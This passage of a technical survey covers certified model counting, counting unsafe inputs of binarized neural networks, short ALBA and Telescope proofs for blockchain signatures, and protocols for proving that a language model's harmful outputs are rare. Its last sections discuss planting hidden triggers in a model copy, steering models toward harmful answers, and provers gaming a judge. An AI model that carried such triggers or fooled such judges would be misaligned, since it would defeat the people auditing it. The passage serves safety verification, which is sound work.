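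Tan and colleagues divide the verification into two parts. They proved the theorem about the algorithm once, in a form that the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL could check. For each run, a certificate then shows that the solver's crucial answers were right. A trusted source supplies the random bits to both the counter and the checker, so the coins are public. For each round, the checker needs four things:

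- the number $m$ of constraints
- a list of solutions, at least as many as the threshold, that satisfy the first $m - 1$ constraints
- a list of all the solutions, fewer than the threshold, that satisfy the first $m$ constraints
- a proof that the formula becomes unsatisfiable if one adds the $m$ constraints and excludes every solution on the second list

In the room example, the first list contains 73 of the 95 solutions that satisfy the first constraint, and the second contains the 46 that satisfy both constraints. The proof shows that no other solution satisfies both.

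The first list shows that $m$ is not too large. The second list and the proof show that it is not too small and that the count is right. Once the random bits are fixed, only one value of $m$ and one count can pass, so a dishonest counter cannot choose a convenient result. It could still fail on purpose for most random bits and succeed mainly on unlucky ones. Each attempt has a probability of at most $\delta$ of accepting a wrong count, but this bound no longer holds if a user keeps trying fresh bits until a certificate passes.

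The first list alone gives a lower-bound protocol in which the prover answers one challenge with 73 members of $S$. If $S$ had fewer than $36 \cdot 2^{m-1}$ members, fewer than 36 of them would satisfy the first $m-1$ constraints on average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that at least 73 do is below 3 percent. It stays below 4 percent even if the prover picks $m$ after seeing all the constraints. So 73 strings are enough to show that a set has at least $36 \cdot 2^{m-1}$ members, for any $m$.

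A list can't show that a set is small, so the certificate also needs the fourth item, a proof of unsatisfiability. This proof is a chain of clauses that ends in a contradiction, with each clause following from earlier ones by a simple rule. As with coNP claims in general, nobody knows how to keep such proofs short for every formula.

Parity constraints make the proofs longer still. Without extra variables, expressing a parity constraint on $k$ variables takes $2^{k-1}$ clauses, which is 524,288 clauses for 20 variables. Tan and colleagues therefore allowed proof steps that use parity constraints directly. For example, if an odd number of $x$, $y$ and $z$ are true, and exactly one of $x$ and $y$ is true, then adding the two constraints shows in one step that $z$ is false. The new proofs were on average 30 times smaller than those from an earlier method where they could compare the two, and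 in one case 8,251 times smaller.

The system was tested on 1,896 formulas from applications such as probabilistic reasoning, circuit analysis, program synthesis and logistics. The tolerance was 0.8 and the error probability 0.2, and each program had 5,000 seconds and 16 gigabytes of memory. ApproxMC counted 1,211 of the formulas without certificates and 1,202 with them, so recording certificates barely reduced the number it could count. The checker confirmed 1,018 of the 1,202 counts, ran out of memory on 138 and ran out of time on 46. On the counts it confirmed, it took 4.6 times as long as the counter on average, because it has to obtain and check nine proofs of unsatisfiability for every formula. With the best of three older methods for these proofs, it could confirm only 623 counts.

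The certificates did not yet cover every improvement to the counter. With the rounding technique and a preprocessing step that finds a smaller set of variables to hash, ApproxMC could count 1,787 of the 1,896 formulas under the same limits, but these counts had no certificates.

### Certifying an exact count

Exact counters have no error probability, but most of them output only a number, which doesn't reveal whether the search made a mistake. Some, such as d4, can also output a circuit that is equivalent to the formula and whose solutions are easy to count. Each "and" in the circuit joins parts that have no variables in common, so their solution counts multiply. Each "or" joins parts that can't both be true, so their counts add. For instance, "$x$ or $y$" becomes "$x$, or (not $x$) and $y$". The first part has two solutions, since $y$ can be true or false, and the second has one, for a total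 of three.

A certificate for the count has to show that the circuit and the formula agree, and this has two halves:

- Every assignment that the circuit accepts satisfies the formula. The formula then has at least as many solutions as the program counted.
- Every assignment that satisfies the formula is one that the circuit accepts. The formula then has no more solutions than that.

The checker can confirm the first half by going through the circuit once for each clause. An "and" guarantees the clause if at least one of its parts does, and an "or" guarantees it if both parts do. For the second half, the checker again needs a proof of unsatisfiability, this time showing that no assignment satisfies the formula but not the circuit.

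In *count-catcher*, Fichte and Szeider (2026) measured the difference using a program that turns certificates of this kind into theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In the median case, showing that no solution was missing took 77 percent of the checking time. The first half and the check that the circuit is easy to count took the other 23 percent. The first half doesn't need a written proof, and leaving it out halved the size of the certificates.

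One test counts the 365,596 ways to place 14 queens on a 14 by 14 chessboard so that none attacks another. A list of them all, with one bit per square, would take about 9 megabytes but would prove only that there are at least that many. The certificate for the exact number takes 18 gigabytes. A certificate's size depends more on the structure of the problem than on the number of solutions. For example, a 12 by 12 board has about $5.3 \cdot 10^{16}$ tilings by dominoes, but the certificate for that count takes half a gigabyte.

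The largest of Fichte and Szeider's theorems is that there are 108,776,032,459,082,956,800 Latin squares of order 8, which are 8 by 8 grids where each of eight symbols appears once in every row and column. They split the count into 737 parts, whose certificates take up 7.9 terabytes and take 90 hours to check.

Within 4,000 seconds, d4 found the count for 123 of 180 formulas from a 2022 counting competition. The certificate generator failed on 26 of those 123, so writing the proof that nothing is missing is often harder than finding the count. The checker ran out of time on one more, which left 96 theorems. The largest certificate among them takes 33.9 gigabytes.

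Checkers can have bugs too. Bryant, Nawrocki and colleagues built both a fast checker and a formally verified one for these certificates. In *Certified Knowledge Compilation with Application to Formally Verified Model Counting* (2025), the verified checker was about 3.5 times slower in the median case. Fichte and Szeider ran both on 91 certificates. The verified checker was always right, but the fast one reported a wrong count on seven because of a bug in its fraction arithmetic. On a random network with 100 nodes, for example, its count was too low by 313,344 out of about $8.3 \cdot 10^{18}$, an error too small to notice by looking at the number.

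Many applications need to count over only some of the variables, treating solutions that agree on those variables as one. Bryant, Tan and Heule (2025) extended the certificates to these counts in *Certifying Projected Knowledge Compilation*.

### Unsafe inputs of neural networks

The same software can count the inputs on which a neural network gives an unwanted output, if a formula can describe the network. This is easiest for binarized networks, where every neuron outputs a single bit and every weight is 1 or −1. For example, a neuron with three inputs might switch on when at least two of these conditions hold: the first input is on, the second is off, the third is on. A formula can express this exactly, without the rounding errors of floating-point arithmetic.

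Suppose such a network classifies an image correctly. In most of this work, an unsafe input is one that differs from the image in at most a given number of bits but gets a different label. Trained networks usually have some unsafe inputs, so counting them is more informative than checking whether any exist.

Baluta, Shen and colleagues proposed counting a neural network's unsafe inputs in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019). They translated each binarized network into a formula with as many solutions as the network has unsafe inputs, then ran an approximate counter on the formula. They also counted inputs that trigger hidden malicious behaviour and inputs on which the network treats people unfairly. Their results have a tolerance and an error probability, as ApproxMC's do, but no certificate.

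Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, defined the corresponding counting problem for deep neural networks in general, proved that it is #P-complete, and gave an exact method. Because exact counting is slow, they also gave a faster randomized method whose bounds on the count hold with a stated probability.

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*, combined counts of this type with certificates. Translating the network into clauses had made this difficult. Each neuron needs many auxiliary variables, so even a network with a few hundred neurons can produce millions of variables and clauses, and the certificate has to record the value of every variable for each solution it lists. Yang and colleagues removed the auxiliary variables by giving the solver and the proof checker built-in rules for neurons.

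The experiments used Baluta and colleagues' benchmark, which has 960 counting problems on networks of various sizes. The tolerance was again 0.8 and the error probability 0.2. Each program had a limit of 5,000 seconds. The counters that produced certificates had 16 gigabytes of memory, and the others had 4.

| Counter | Type of result | Counted | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganak | exact | 424 | – |
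| ApproxMC | approximate | 770 | – |
| ApproxMC with built-in neurons | approximate | 868 | – |
| ApproxMC with the 2024 certificates | approximate | 663 | 41 |
| ApproxMC with built-in neurons and certificates | approximate | 832 | 827 |

On the problems that both certified versions completed, the new version was 218 times faster on average, including checking time. The certificates also exposed a bug that ordinary testing had missed in the new solver's rules for neurons.

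Counting is much harder than finding one unsafe input. The new solver took at most 75 seconds on each of the 960 problems to decide whether an unsafe input exists. 125 of the problems had no unsafe input, and the checker confirmed the proof for 124 of them within its 500-second limit.

For example, about 79.4 million images differ in at most five pixels from a given image of 100 black or white pixels. If the certified count of unsafe images among them is 10,000, the true number should be between 5,556 and 18,000, which means that between one in 14,300 and one in 4,400 of the nearby images is unsafe. The range misses the true number with probability at most 20 percent, and more rounds would lower that probability. This share counts all nearby images equally, so it doesn't show how often unsafe ones occur in use. At this density, testing a few hundred thousand random nearby images would also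 give a rough estimate, so hashing is needed only when unsafe inputs are much rarer.

Yang and colleagues describe the earlier methods based on solvers and counters as limited to toy networks with hundreds of neurons in a few layers. Other verification tools can handle much larger networks with ordinary weights, but they only determine whether an unsafe input exists, and they have repeatedly given wrong answers in annual competitions. In mid-2025 there was no fully verified proof checker for these tools. Large generative models have billions of weights, far more than any of these counters can handle.

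## Shorter proofs that a set is large, 2023 to 2026

The lower-bound protocol takes little work when the two possible sizes are far apart, but the work grows steeply as they get closer. This hardly mattered while theorists used the protocol only to classify problems. It became a practical concern with blockchains, ledgers that thousands of computers keep jointly, where a newcomer may want proof that the owners of 80 percent of the currency, rather than just 60 percent, have signed the latest version. Since 2023, cryptographers have found much shorter proofs for such cases.

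### Why close sizes are costly

Suppose a million people can sign a message, and a prover has collected 800,000 signatures. The verifier should almost always accept him, and almost never accept anyone with 600,000 or fewer. Cryptographers want each kind of error to have probability at most $2^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda = 128$ is a common choice.

The simplest method is to play the 1986 game many times and count the prover's successes. Telling apart two success rates that differ by a fraction $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ games, because chance fluctuations hide the difference in a shorter series.

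The usual proof needs even more games. If $\mu$ members match the challenge on average, an honest prover is sure to succeed only with probability $\mu - \mu^2/2$. His advantage over a cheating prover is about $\varepsilon\mu$, and it survives the deduction of $\mu^2/2$ only if $\mu$ is no larger than about $\varepsilon$. The two rates then differ by only about $\varepsilon^2$. Chaidos and colleagues work this version out for a ratio $x$ between the two sizes and arrive at

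$$8\lambda\left(\frac{x}{x-1}\right)^4$$

games. For $x = 4/3$, that makes 262,144 games to vouch for 800,000 signatures.

The version with lists of members does far better. To reduce both errors to $2^{-128}$, a large set must have $2^{256}$ times as many lists as a small one, which requires lists of 617 signatures. But an honest prover would have to search $800{,}000^{617}$ lists for one with the right hash value, which no real computer could do.

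### About 325 signatures out of 800,000

Pyrros Chaidos, Aggelos Kiayias, Leonid Reyzin and Anatoliy Zinovyev shortened the list and made it easy to find. In their approximate lower bound argument, or ALBA, a prover who holds $n_p$ items convinces a verifier that he holds more than $n_f$. He sends about

$$\frac{\lambda + \log \lambda}{\log(n_p/n_f)}$$

of them, with logarithms to base 2. In the example this is $135/0.415$, or about 325.

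Both parties can evaluate a public function $H$ that behaves as if someone had tossed fresh coins for every input. In practice, a cryptographic hash function plays this part. The verifier doesn't have to send a challenge, so the prover can publish one proof for everybody. (The verifier can also send a random seed for $H$, which gives a two-message protocol with public coins.)

In the simplest version, a valid proof is any list of $u$ items on which $H$ outputs 1, and $H$ does so with a tiny probability $r$. A cheating prover has $n_f^u$ lists to try, so the chance that any of them is valid is at most $r\,n_f^u$. Setting $r = 2^{-\lambda}/n_f^u$ makes this $2^{-\lambda}$. An honest prover has $n_p^u$ lists, of which

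$$\mu = 2^{-\lambda}\left(\frac{n_p}{n_f}\right)^u$$

are valid on average. Since $H$ treats all lists independently, the probability that none is valid is at most $e^{-\mu}$. For this to be $2^{-128}$, $\mu$ only has to be about 89.

With a pairwise independent hash function, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the honest prover's chance of failure only by $1/\mu$, so a bound of $2^{-128}$ would require $\mu = 2^{128}$. With a fully independent one, the list can shrink from 617 signatures to about 325.

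The proof can't get much shorter. Suppose an honest prover reveals $u$ of his $n_p$ items, and $n_f$ of the $n_p$ are chosen at random. The chosen items include every revealed item with probability about $(n_f/n_p)^u$, and then a proof exists that someone with only those $n_f$ items could have sent. This probability must be at most $2^{-\lambda}$, so $u$ must be at least about $\lambda/\log(n_p/n_f)$, or 308 in the example, give or take a small constant.

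This minimum applies when the verifier has to see an item to know that it is valid. If the validity check is a known program, the prover can instead use a SNARK, a very short proof that a computation came out as claimed. However, making a SNARK for hundreds of thousands of signatures takes a lot of computation. An ALBA works even if human judges decide which items are valid.

The claim also differs slightly from the one in 1986. All million possible signatures exist as strings, whether or not anyone has produced them, so the verifier wants to know how many the prover holds. Chaidos and colleagues show that anyone who watched which strings the prover fed into $H$ could collect more than $n_f$ valid items from them, except with probability $2^{-\lambda}$. A prover who could forge signatures could hold as many as he liked.

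### The Telescope construction

The simple version still requires a hopeless search. The Telescope construction avoids it by testing a list every time it grows, so that the prover can drop the bad ones early:

1. The prover starts with $d$ empty lists, numbered from 1 to $d$.
2. He tries to extend each list by each of his items. He keeps an extended list if $H$ outputs 1 on it, which happens with probability $1/n_p$.
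3. He repeats this until the lists have $u$ items.
4. A finished list is a valid proof if it passes one last test, which it does with probability $q$.

For $\lambda = 128$ and a ratio of 4/3, one can take $u = 327$, $d$ about 58,000 and $q = 1/327$. An honest prover finds one surviving extension per list on average, so he can expect about 58,000 lists after every step and about 177 valid proofs at the end. A cheating prover with 600,000 items loses a quarter of his lists at each step. After 39 steps he can expect less than one list to remain, with 288 steps to go. His chance of finding a valid proof is below $2^{-128}$.

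The honest prover's results vary widely around the average. Most starting lists die out and a few have many descendants, which is why he needs so many starting lists. Chaidos and colleagues prove that each one leads to a valid proof with probability at least about 1/654, so the chance that all 58,000 fail is at most $2^{-128}$.

The verifier follows only one list, which takes 327 membership checks and about as many evaluations of $H$. The prover can examine one starting list at a time and stop at the first valid proof. But he has to try 800,000 extensions for every list he reaches, and the bound on his average work is about 340 billion evaluations of $H$.

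Sorting the items in advance removes most of this work. The prover hashes each item once, into one of $n_p$ bins. To extend a list, he hashes the list to a bin and may use only the items in that bin. There is one item per bin on average, so he no longer tries items that don't fit. The average number of evaluations falls from order $n_p\lambda^2$ to $n_p$ plus a term of order $\lambda^2$.

With 800,000 items, the risk that they fall into the bins unevenly is too large for an error of $2^{-128}$. For small sets, Chaidos, Kiayias and colleagues, in *Approximate Lower Bound Arguments (ALBA)*, therefore let a single attempt fail up to half the time and have the verifier accept a proof from any of $\lambda$ independent attempts. This adds only a few items to the proof, and the prover in the example needs tens of millions of evaluations. For a ratio of 2, they give a proof length of 141 items, and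 the proved minimum is more than 125.

### Weights, and items in many hands

On many blockchains a signature counts in proportion to the signer's stake, the amount of currency behind it. There may be $2^{64}$ coins, too many to treat each as a separate item, so Chaidos and colleagues first hold a lottery among them. If each coin wins with probability 1 in 100,000, a signer with 2 million coins should have about 20 winners. It doesn't matter which coins win, so the scheme uses $H$ to draw only the number of winners from the right distribution, rather than drawing a lot for each coin. It then runs Telescope on the winning coins. At a ratio of 60 to 40, the weights lengthen the proof from 232 items to 237.

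A lottery also helps when each signer holds only their own signature. Sending every signature to one place would burden the network, so each signer can hash their signature and send it only if it wins. In the simplest scheme, a collector combines a fixed number of winning signatures into a proof, and the verifier checks that they all won. This again compares two frequencies, so the proof is long. If the collector runs Telescope on the winning signatures, the proof is nearly as short as with a single prover, but signers have to send many more signatures.

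The table shows the number of items in a proof with $\lambda = 128$. The numbers in brackets show how many items the signers send to the collector on average.

| Ratio of sizes | 1986 game, repeated | Lottery alone | Lottery and Telescope | Telescope, one prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 40 | 82,944 | 4,328 (5,264) | 262 (114,264) | 232 |
| 66 to 33 | 16,384 | 1,488 (2,062) | 151 (49,929) | 136 |
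| 80 to 20 | 3,237 | 380 (702) | 74 (23,104) | 68 |

### From signatures to certificates

Counting signatures this way requires a scheme in which each key has only one valid signature per message. Otherwise a cheating prover with a few keys could produce thousands of signatures and count each as an item. Checking that the keys in the proof are all different doesn't stop him, because the proof shows only a small part of his collection and he can keep making signatures until he finds a suitable list. Alternatively, the prover can use the public keys as the items and attach a signature to each key in the proof. This works with any signature scheme, but it is then harder to guarantee that he holds enough signatures.

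Mithril, a system for the Cardano blockchain, needs such proofs. As Input Output Group describe it, a quorum of the network's operators signs a snapshot of the network's state at regular intervals, so that a new computer can join within minutes. Mithril is in production, according to Input Output Group's *Mithril moves to Teragone*. It chooses signatures by a lottery similar to the simple one above. In October 2024, a certificate took up 56 kilobytes, and the developers wanted to shrink it to about 5 so that it would fit into a block header.

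*Research Engineering Sync* (2025), a set of meeting notes, describes an attempt to combine Mithril with Telescope. The team had a draft implementation in February 2025. In March they ran into a difficulty because a Telescope proof may contain the same item twice, which Mithril doesn't allow. In April they were still working out the parameters.

Raynaud (2026) reports in *Mithril Team Update* that by June 2026 the team was building recursive SNARKs, which can prove the validity of other SNARKs. In another *Mithril Team Update*, Raynaud mentions finished documentation for SNARKs and for plain concatenation of signatures. Chaidos and colleagues suggest combining an ALBA with a SNARK. The ALBA would cut hundreds of thousands of signatures to a few hundred, and the SNARK would prove that those few hundred form a valid ALBA.

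Some signature schemes make the list unnecessary because they can merge many signatures into one. Cardano's *Ouroboros Linear Leios*, a proposal for processing more transactions, requires votes from a set share of the stake, for example 75 percent. Input Output Group's *Leios monthly spotlight* describes a test in which BLS, one of these schemes, turned about 12 kilobytes of votes into a certificate of about 5 kilobytes. An ALBA doesn't need signatures that can be merged, so it also works with signature schemes that resist quantum computers, provided the signatures are unique.

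Chaidos and colleagues found another use for ALBAs inside SNARKs. In a 2023 method by Chaya Ganesh and colleagues, the prover encodes a secret as a polynomial of degree $d$ and shows that he has evaluated it at more than $d$ points, which are enough to reconstruct it. He is therefore claiming that his set of evaluations is large. For a proof that reveals 64 of the values, with $\lambda = 128$, the original method takes about $256d$ evaluations and an ALBA takes about $4.3d$.

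### A long run of heads

Telescope is meant for real computers. In *Cryptography Meets Worst-case Complexity* (2025), Ilango and Lombardi needed short proofs for sizes that differ by a tiny fraction $\varepsilon$, and it didn't matter how long the prover had to search.

They explain their idea with a coin that is either fair or lands heads with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$. Without a prover, the verifier needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ tosses to tell which. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and an error of 10 percent, that is about 16,400 tosses, while 233 are enough with a prover.

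Take a very long sequence of tosses and cut it into $M = 2^\ell/10$ blocks of $\ell$ tosses each. The prover points to a block that is all heads, and the verifier looks only at that block. If the coin is fair, each block is all heads with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The expected number of such blocks is 1/10, so the prover has one to show with probability at most 1/10. If the coin is biased, the expected number is

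$$\frac{2^\ell}{10}\left(\frac{1}{2}+\varepsilon\right)^{\ell} = \frac{(1+2\varepsilon)^\ell}{10}.$$

For any $x$ between 0 and 1, $(1+x)^{1/x}$ is at least 2. With $x = 2\varepsilon$ and $\ell = 7/(2\varepsilon)$, the expected number of all-heads blocks is therefore at least $2^7/10 = 12.8$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that there are none is at most $1/12.8$, or about 8 percent. Both error probabilities are at most 10 percent, and the verifier looks at only $7/(2\varepsilon)$ tosses. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this formula gives 350 tosses, but 233 are enough, because the expected numbers of all-heads blocks are then 0.1 and 10.1.

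With 233 tosses per block, there are about $10^{69}$ blocks, far too many for anyone to toss. But Chebyshev's inequality needs independence only between pairs of blocks, so the verifier can describe the whole sequence with a short key. Let $S$ be a set of $n$-bit strings whose density is either at least $(1+\varepsilon)\delta$ or below $\delta$, with $\varepsilon$ at most 1:

1. The verifier sends the key of a pairwise independent hash function that turns each number from 1 to $M$ into a block of $\ell$ strings. Here $\ell = 7/\varepsilon$ and $M = 1/(10\,\delta^\ell)$.
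2. The prover replies with the number of a block whose strings all belong to $S$, and a witness for each string.
3. The verifier computes the block from its number and checks the witnesses.

The proof is the same as for the coin, with $\delta$ in place of 1/2. (The number of blocks printed in the paper is right only for densities near 1/2 and too small for sparse sets, but the calculation there works with the value given here.) Ilango and Lombardi's theorem states that this two-message, public-coin protocol takes time

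$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \cdot |C| \cdot \mathrm{poly}(n),$$

where $|C|$ is the size of the circuit that checks membership. They put the cost of the Goldwasser–Sipser protocol at $1/\varepsilon^2$. That is the cost of counting successes. The version with lists of members also gets by with about $1/\varepsilon$ of them, and so does Telescope. Ilango and Lombardi's protocol is the list version turned around. Instead of hashing a list that the prover sends, the verifier expands a number into a list.

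Ilango and Lombardi needed the saving for pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that looks random. They wanted generators that nobody can attack much faster than by trying every seed. Their security proof converts an attack that takes time $T$ and beats chance by $\varepsilon$ into proofs that circuits are unsatisfiable. They assume that for circuits with $n$ inputs, no such proofs are much shorter than a table of all $2^n$ inputs. (They also assume indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong method for scrambling programs.) Suppose a fast attack beats chance by $2^{-0.6n}$. If the proof length grows as $T/\varepsilon^2$, the proofs have length about $2^{1.2n}$, which is longer than the table and so doesn't contradict the assumption. If it grows as $T/\varepsilon$, they have length about $2^{0.6n}$, which does. The 2026 algorithms for 3-SAT don't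 refute the assumption about proof length, because they don't speed up the search for general circuits.

### Withheld members

Neither method can show that a set is small, because the prover can withhold members. If the prover fails to produce an ALBA, the verifier learns nothing about how many signatures he holds. In the coin protocol, a prover can claim that no block is all heads, and the verifier would have to search $10^{69}$ blocks to contradict him.

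Ilango and Lombardi obtain an upper bound in one special case, which is the central step of their security proof. The case concerns an algorithm that decides whether a circuit is satisfiable, and is right with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$ on circuits with at most one satisfying input. The algorithm outputs "unsatisfiable" on at least a fraction $1/2 + \varepsilon$ of its coin sequences if the circuit is unsatisfiable, and on at most $1/2 - \varepsilon$ if it has one satisfying input. The prover shows that the set of sequences giving "unsatisfiable" is large, which also shows that the algorithm outputs "satisfiable" on less than half of all coin sequences.

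This works because the verifier can run the algorithm on any coin sequence and see which of the two outputs it gives, and because each output comes from about half of the sequences. For a sparse set, proving that the complement is large still takes too many membership checks to be useful.

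## Showing that a model's bad outputs are rare

Suppose a developer says that its language model gives a dangerous answer at most once in a billion runs, and a regulator wants proof. The developer is claiming that the set of runs with dangerous answers is small. The programs that certify such claims for small networks can't handle a model with billions of weights, and language model researchers have mostly estimated such rates instead of proving them. The worked examples with hash values below apply the protocols of the 1980s to this case, which their inventors did not consider.

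### Seeds, outputs and prompts

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one with random numbers that it generates from a seed of, say, 64 bits. For a fixed model, prompt and settings, the seed determines the answer. The claim that bad outputs are rare can then be about three different sets:

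- Bad seeds are the seeds that lead to a bad answer to a given prompt. Their density is the failure rate on that prompt.
- Bad outputs are the different bad answers that the model can give to that prompt.
- Triggering prompts are the prompts that the model answers badly.

The number of bad outputs is a poor guide to the failure rate, which also depends on how probable each one is. A model that gives a single bad answer one time in ten fails 10 percent of the time, whereas a model with a trillion possible bad answers, each with probability $10^{-24}$, fails one time in a trillion. The number of prompts that trigger bad outputs is no better as a measure of risk, because someone who has found one such prompt can often turn it into thousands by adding harmless characters. The risk depends on how often people send those prompts.

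Which prompts count as triggering also depends on the definition. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. They first had each model answer by always picking the most likely token, then drew 10,000 random answers to each request. Another model judged the answers. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

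| Model | Most likely tokens only | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To check whether a seed is bad, the verifier runs the model once with that seed and judges the answer. This requires the model's weights, and software that gives the same answer for the same seed on every machine. Someone who can only send prompts to the developer's server can't run this check.

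A set of outputs needs a probability cut-off, because most models give almost every string some tiny probability. The verifier can check the cut-off with little compute. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a single pass through the model gives the probability of a particular answer.

If the model always picks the most likely token, one run is enough to check whether a prompt is triggering. If the answers are random and a prompt counts as triggering when more than 1 percent of them are bad, then whether it is triggering depends on the fraction of random seeds that produce bad answers. A prover can use the lower-bound protocol to show that a prompt is triggering, but needs an upper bound to show that it isn't.

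### Who decides what is bad

If a program with fixed settings judges the answers, it becomes part of the membership check. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest defining buggy code as code for which GPT-4, when asked whether it contains bugs, ends its reply with YES. A proof about this set is about GPT-4's verdicts. The judge's false alarms therefore limit how low a rate an honest developer can prove. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, about one seed in 10,000 counts as bad even if the model never gives a bad answer, so an honest developer cannot prove a rate of one in a billion.

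*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that the classical theory assumes a verifier who carries out every check exactly. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a language model working as verifier near the limit of its competence may reject a sound argument, which breaks completeness, or miss a flaw, which breaks soundness. In the lower-bound protocol, the prover also chooses which answer the judge sees, so he can look for one that the judge gets wrong.

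When people judge the answers, the developer's reviewers and the regulator's may disagree. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* gives a protocol for this case. The developer states how many answers in a sample are bad, and the regulator secretly picks one answer to check. The regulator asks for separate totals for the two halves of the sample, then for the two halves of whichever half contains its answer, and so on until only that answer is left. Its own reviewers then judge the answer. The two parties repeat this many times. A false total causes mismatches between the developer's count and the reviewers' judgment more often than honest disagreement does.

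The protocol works only if the gap between an acceptable rate and an unacceptable one is more than twice the share of answers on which the reviewers disagree. If they disagree on one answer in a thousand, the gap has to be more than two in a thousand, so people can't use the protocol to settle a claim about a rate of one in a billion.

### A critic who says that bad answers are common

Suppose a critic says that the failure rate is one in a million, while the developer says it is one in a billion. These rates are close to $2^{-20}$ and $2^{-30}$, so about $2^{44}$ of the 64-bit seeds are bad if the critic is right, and about $2^{34}$ if the developer is.

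The critic can use the lower-bound protocol with 39 output bits, replying with a bad seed. If the critic is right, he fails with probability at most $2^{39}/2^{44} = 1/32$. If the developer is right, the critic succeeds with probability at most $2^{34}/2^{39} = 1/32$. The verifier runs the model once, judges one answer, and doesn't need to trust the critic, who may be a competitor with a reason to lie.

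The critic's work is manageable too. With Carter and Wegman's random table of bits, the seeds that hash to the target are the solutions of 39 linear equations in 64 unknown bits, so he can list them without trying the others. There are about $2^{25}$ of them, or 34 million. If he is right, about 32 of them produce bad answers, and he finds the first after about a million runs, no more than he would need if he could search all the seeds.

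The critic has to do more computation when the two rates are closer together. To distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in two million, the parties can play 444 games in parallel, which is enough when the rates differ by a factor of two. The critic has to run the model on about 524,000 seeds in each game, or about 233 million runs in total, while the verifier runs it at most 444 times.

Triggering prompts are harder to find because they can be extremely rare among all strings. A critic usually can't find them by searching the strings that hash to a target, so he must supply his own collection. With the Telescope construction, he can prove that the collection is large by showing a few hundred of its prompts. Such a proof may not mean much, because one prompt easily yields many variants.

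### A developer who says that they are rare

The developer has to prove that bad outputs are rare. It could try to show that many seeds lead to good outputs, but a verifier that treats the model as a black box would still have to run it about a billion times.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* shows when a developer's help saves the verifier work. Let $g$ be the gap between the acceptable and unacceptable values of some rate. In the simplest protocol, the verifier sends a short key that describes about $1/g^2$ pairwise independent seeds. The developer runs the model on all of them and reports the verdicts. The verifier checks that their average fits the claim and repeats about $1/g$ runs itself. For an accuracy of around 90 percent and a gap of one percentage point, the developer does on the order of 10,000 runs, which the verifier would otherwise have to do itself, and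 the verifier does on the order of 100.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* also proves, by the argument with hidden members, that the verifier needs at least about $1/g$ runs. For rates near one in a billion, the gap is about a billionth, and the developer's involvement helps little. Telling one in a billion from two in a billion takes at least 330 million runs with a prover, and 30 billion are enough without one. The quadratic saving disappears because chance fluctuations are small when the event is rare, so direct sampling also needs only about $1/g$ runs.

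A simpler test is to run the model many times and look for any bad answer. If the failure rate were one in a billion, the probability of seeing no bad answers in three billion runs would be $e^{-3}$, or about 5 percent. At a thousand runs per second, the test takes 35 days.

A developer can do its part of the work once for many auditors. It first fixes the model, the judge and a program that generates test prompts, and then derives the test cases from a public random value such as a lottery result. The developer runs the model on these cases, and every auditor spot-checks the same results with fresh secret choices.

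Such a certificate applies only to that model and to the generated prompts. If $\tau$ is the distance between the generated prompts and those that real users send, on the scale from 0 to 1 used earlier, the failure rate in real use can differ from the rate on generated prompts by as much as $\tau$. Extending a claim of one failure in a billion to real use would require showing that $\tau$ is no more than about a billionth, which the protocols do not do.

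### Waiting for a secret bad seed

Fortnow's upper-bound protocol seems to require less computation. With the same numbers as before, the verifier holds a secret, random bad seed and sends the developer a 39-bit hash of it. If there are only $2^{34}$ bad seeds, the developer can name the right one with probability at least 31/32. If there are $2^{44}$, the developer succeeds with probability at most 1/32. To find the candidates, the developer runs the model on the 34 million seeds with that hash value. (If nobody could invert the hash function, the developer would have to go through all $2^{64}$ seeds.) The verifier doesn't run the model during the protocol.

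But first the verifier needs the secret seed. It can run the model on private random seeds until one gives a bad answer, and the first bad seed it finds is uniformly random, as the protocol requires. If the developer's claim is true, this takes about a billion runs. The verifier no longer needs the protocol after ten million runs without a bad answer, because a rate of one in a million is already very unlikely. At that rate, the chance of seeing no bad answers would be only 1 in 22,000.

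The number of runs before the first bad answer is even better evidence than the protocol. If the first bad answer comes after a billion runs, the verifier can reject any rate above 3.5 in a billion, because at such a rate the probability of waiting that long is below 1/32. The protocol can keep both of its error probabilities at 1/32 only if the two rates it distinguishes between differ by a factor of about a thousand.

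The protocol can't start until the verifier finds a bad seed, so it can't certify the safest possible model, which has none.

### Other sources of secret examples

If a verifier gets a bad example in some way other than waiting for one, the upper-bound protocol covers only the part of the set that the verifier's source usually draws from, and it fails if the developer can learn or guess the example.

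A verifier could plant examples by training hidden triggers into a copy of the model and asking the developer to find them. It can choose these triggers uniformly from some set and keep them secret, but that set is not the set of natural triggers, which the model already had. If the developer finds 90 of 100 planted triggers, its search probably finds about 90% of triggers of that kind. If it also reports 18 natural triggers, and natural triggers are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about 20 natural triggers in all. But natural triggers that work in unexpected ways may be much harder to find, and the test gives no bound on how many of those there are.

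An independent generator of bad answers looks more promising. Angell and colleagues make unsafe versions of a model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. These versions give harmful answers much more often. For each harmful answer $x$, they can compute its probability $p(x)$ under the original model and its probability $q(x)$ under the unsafe one.

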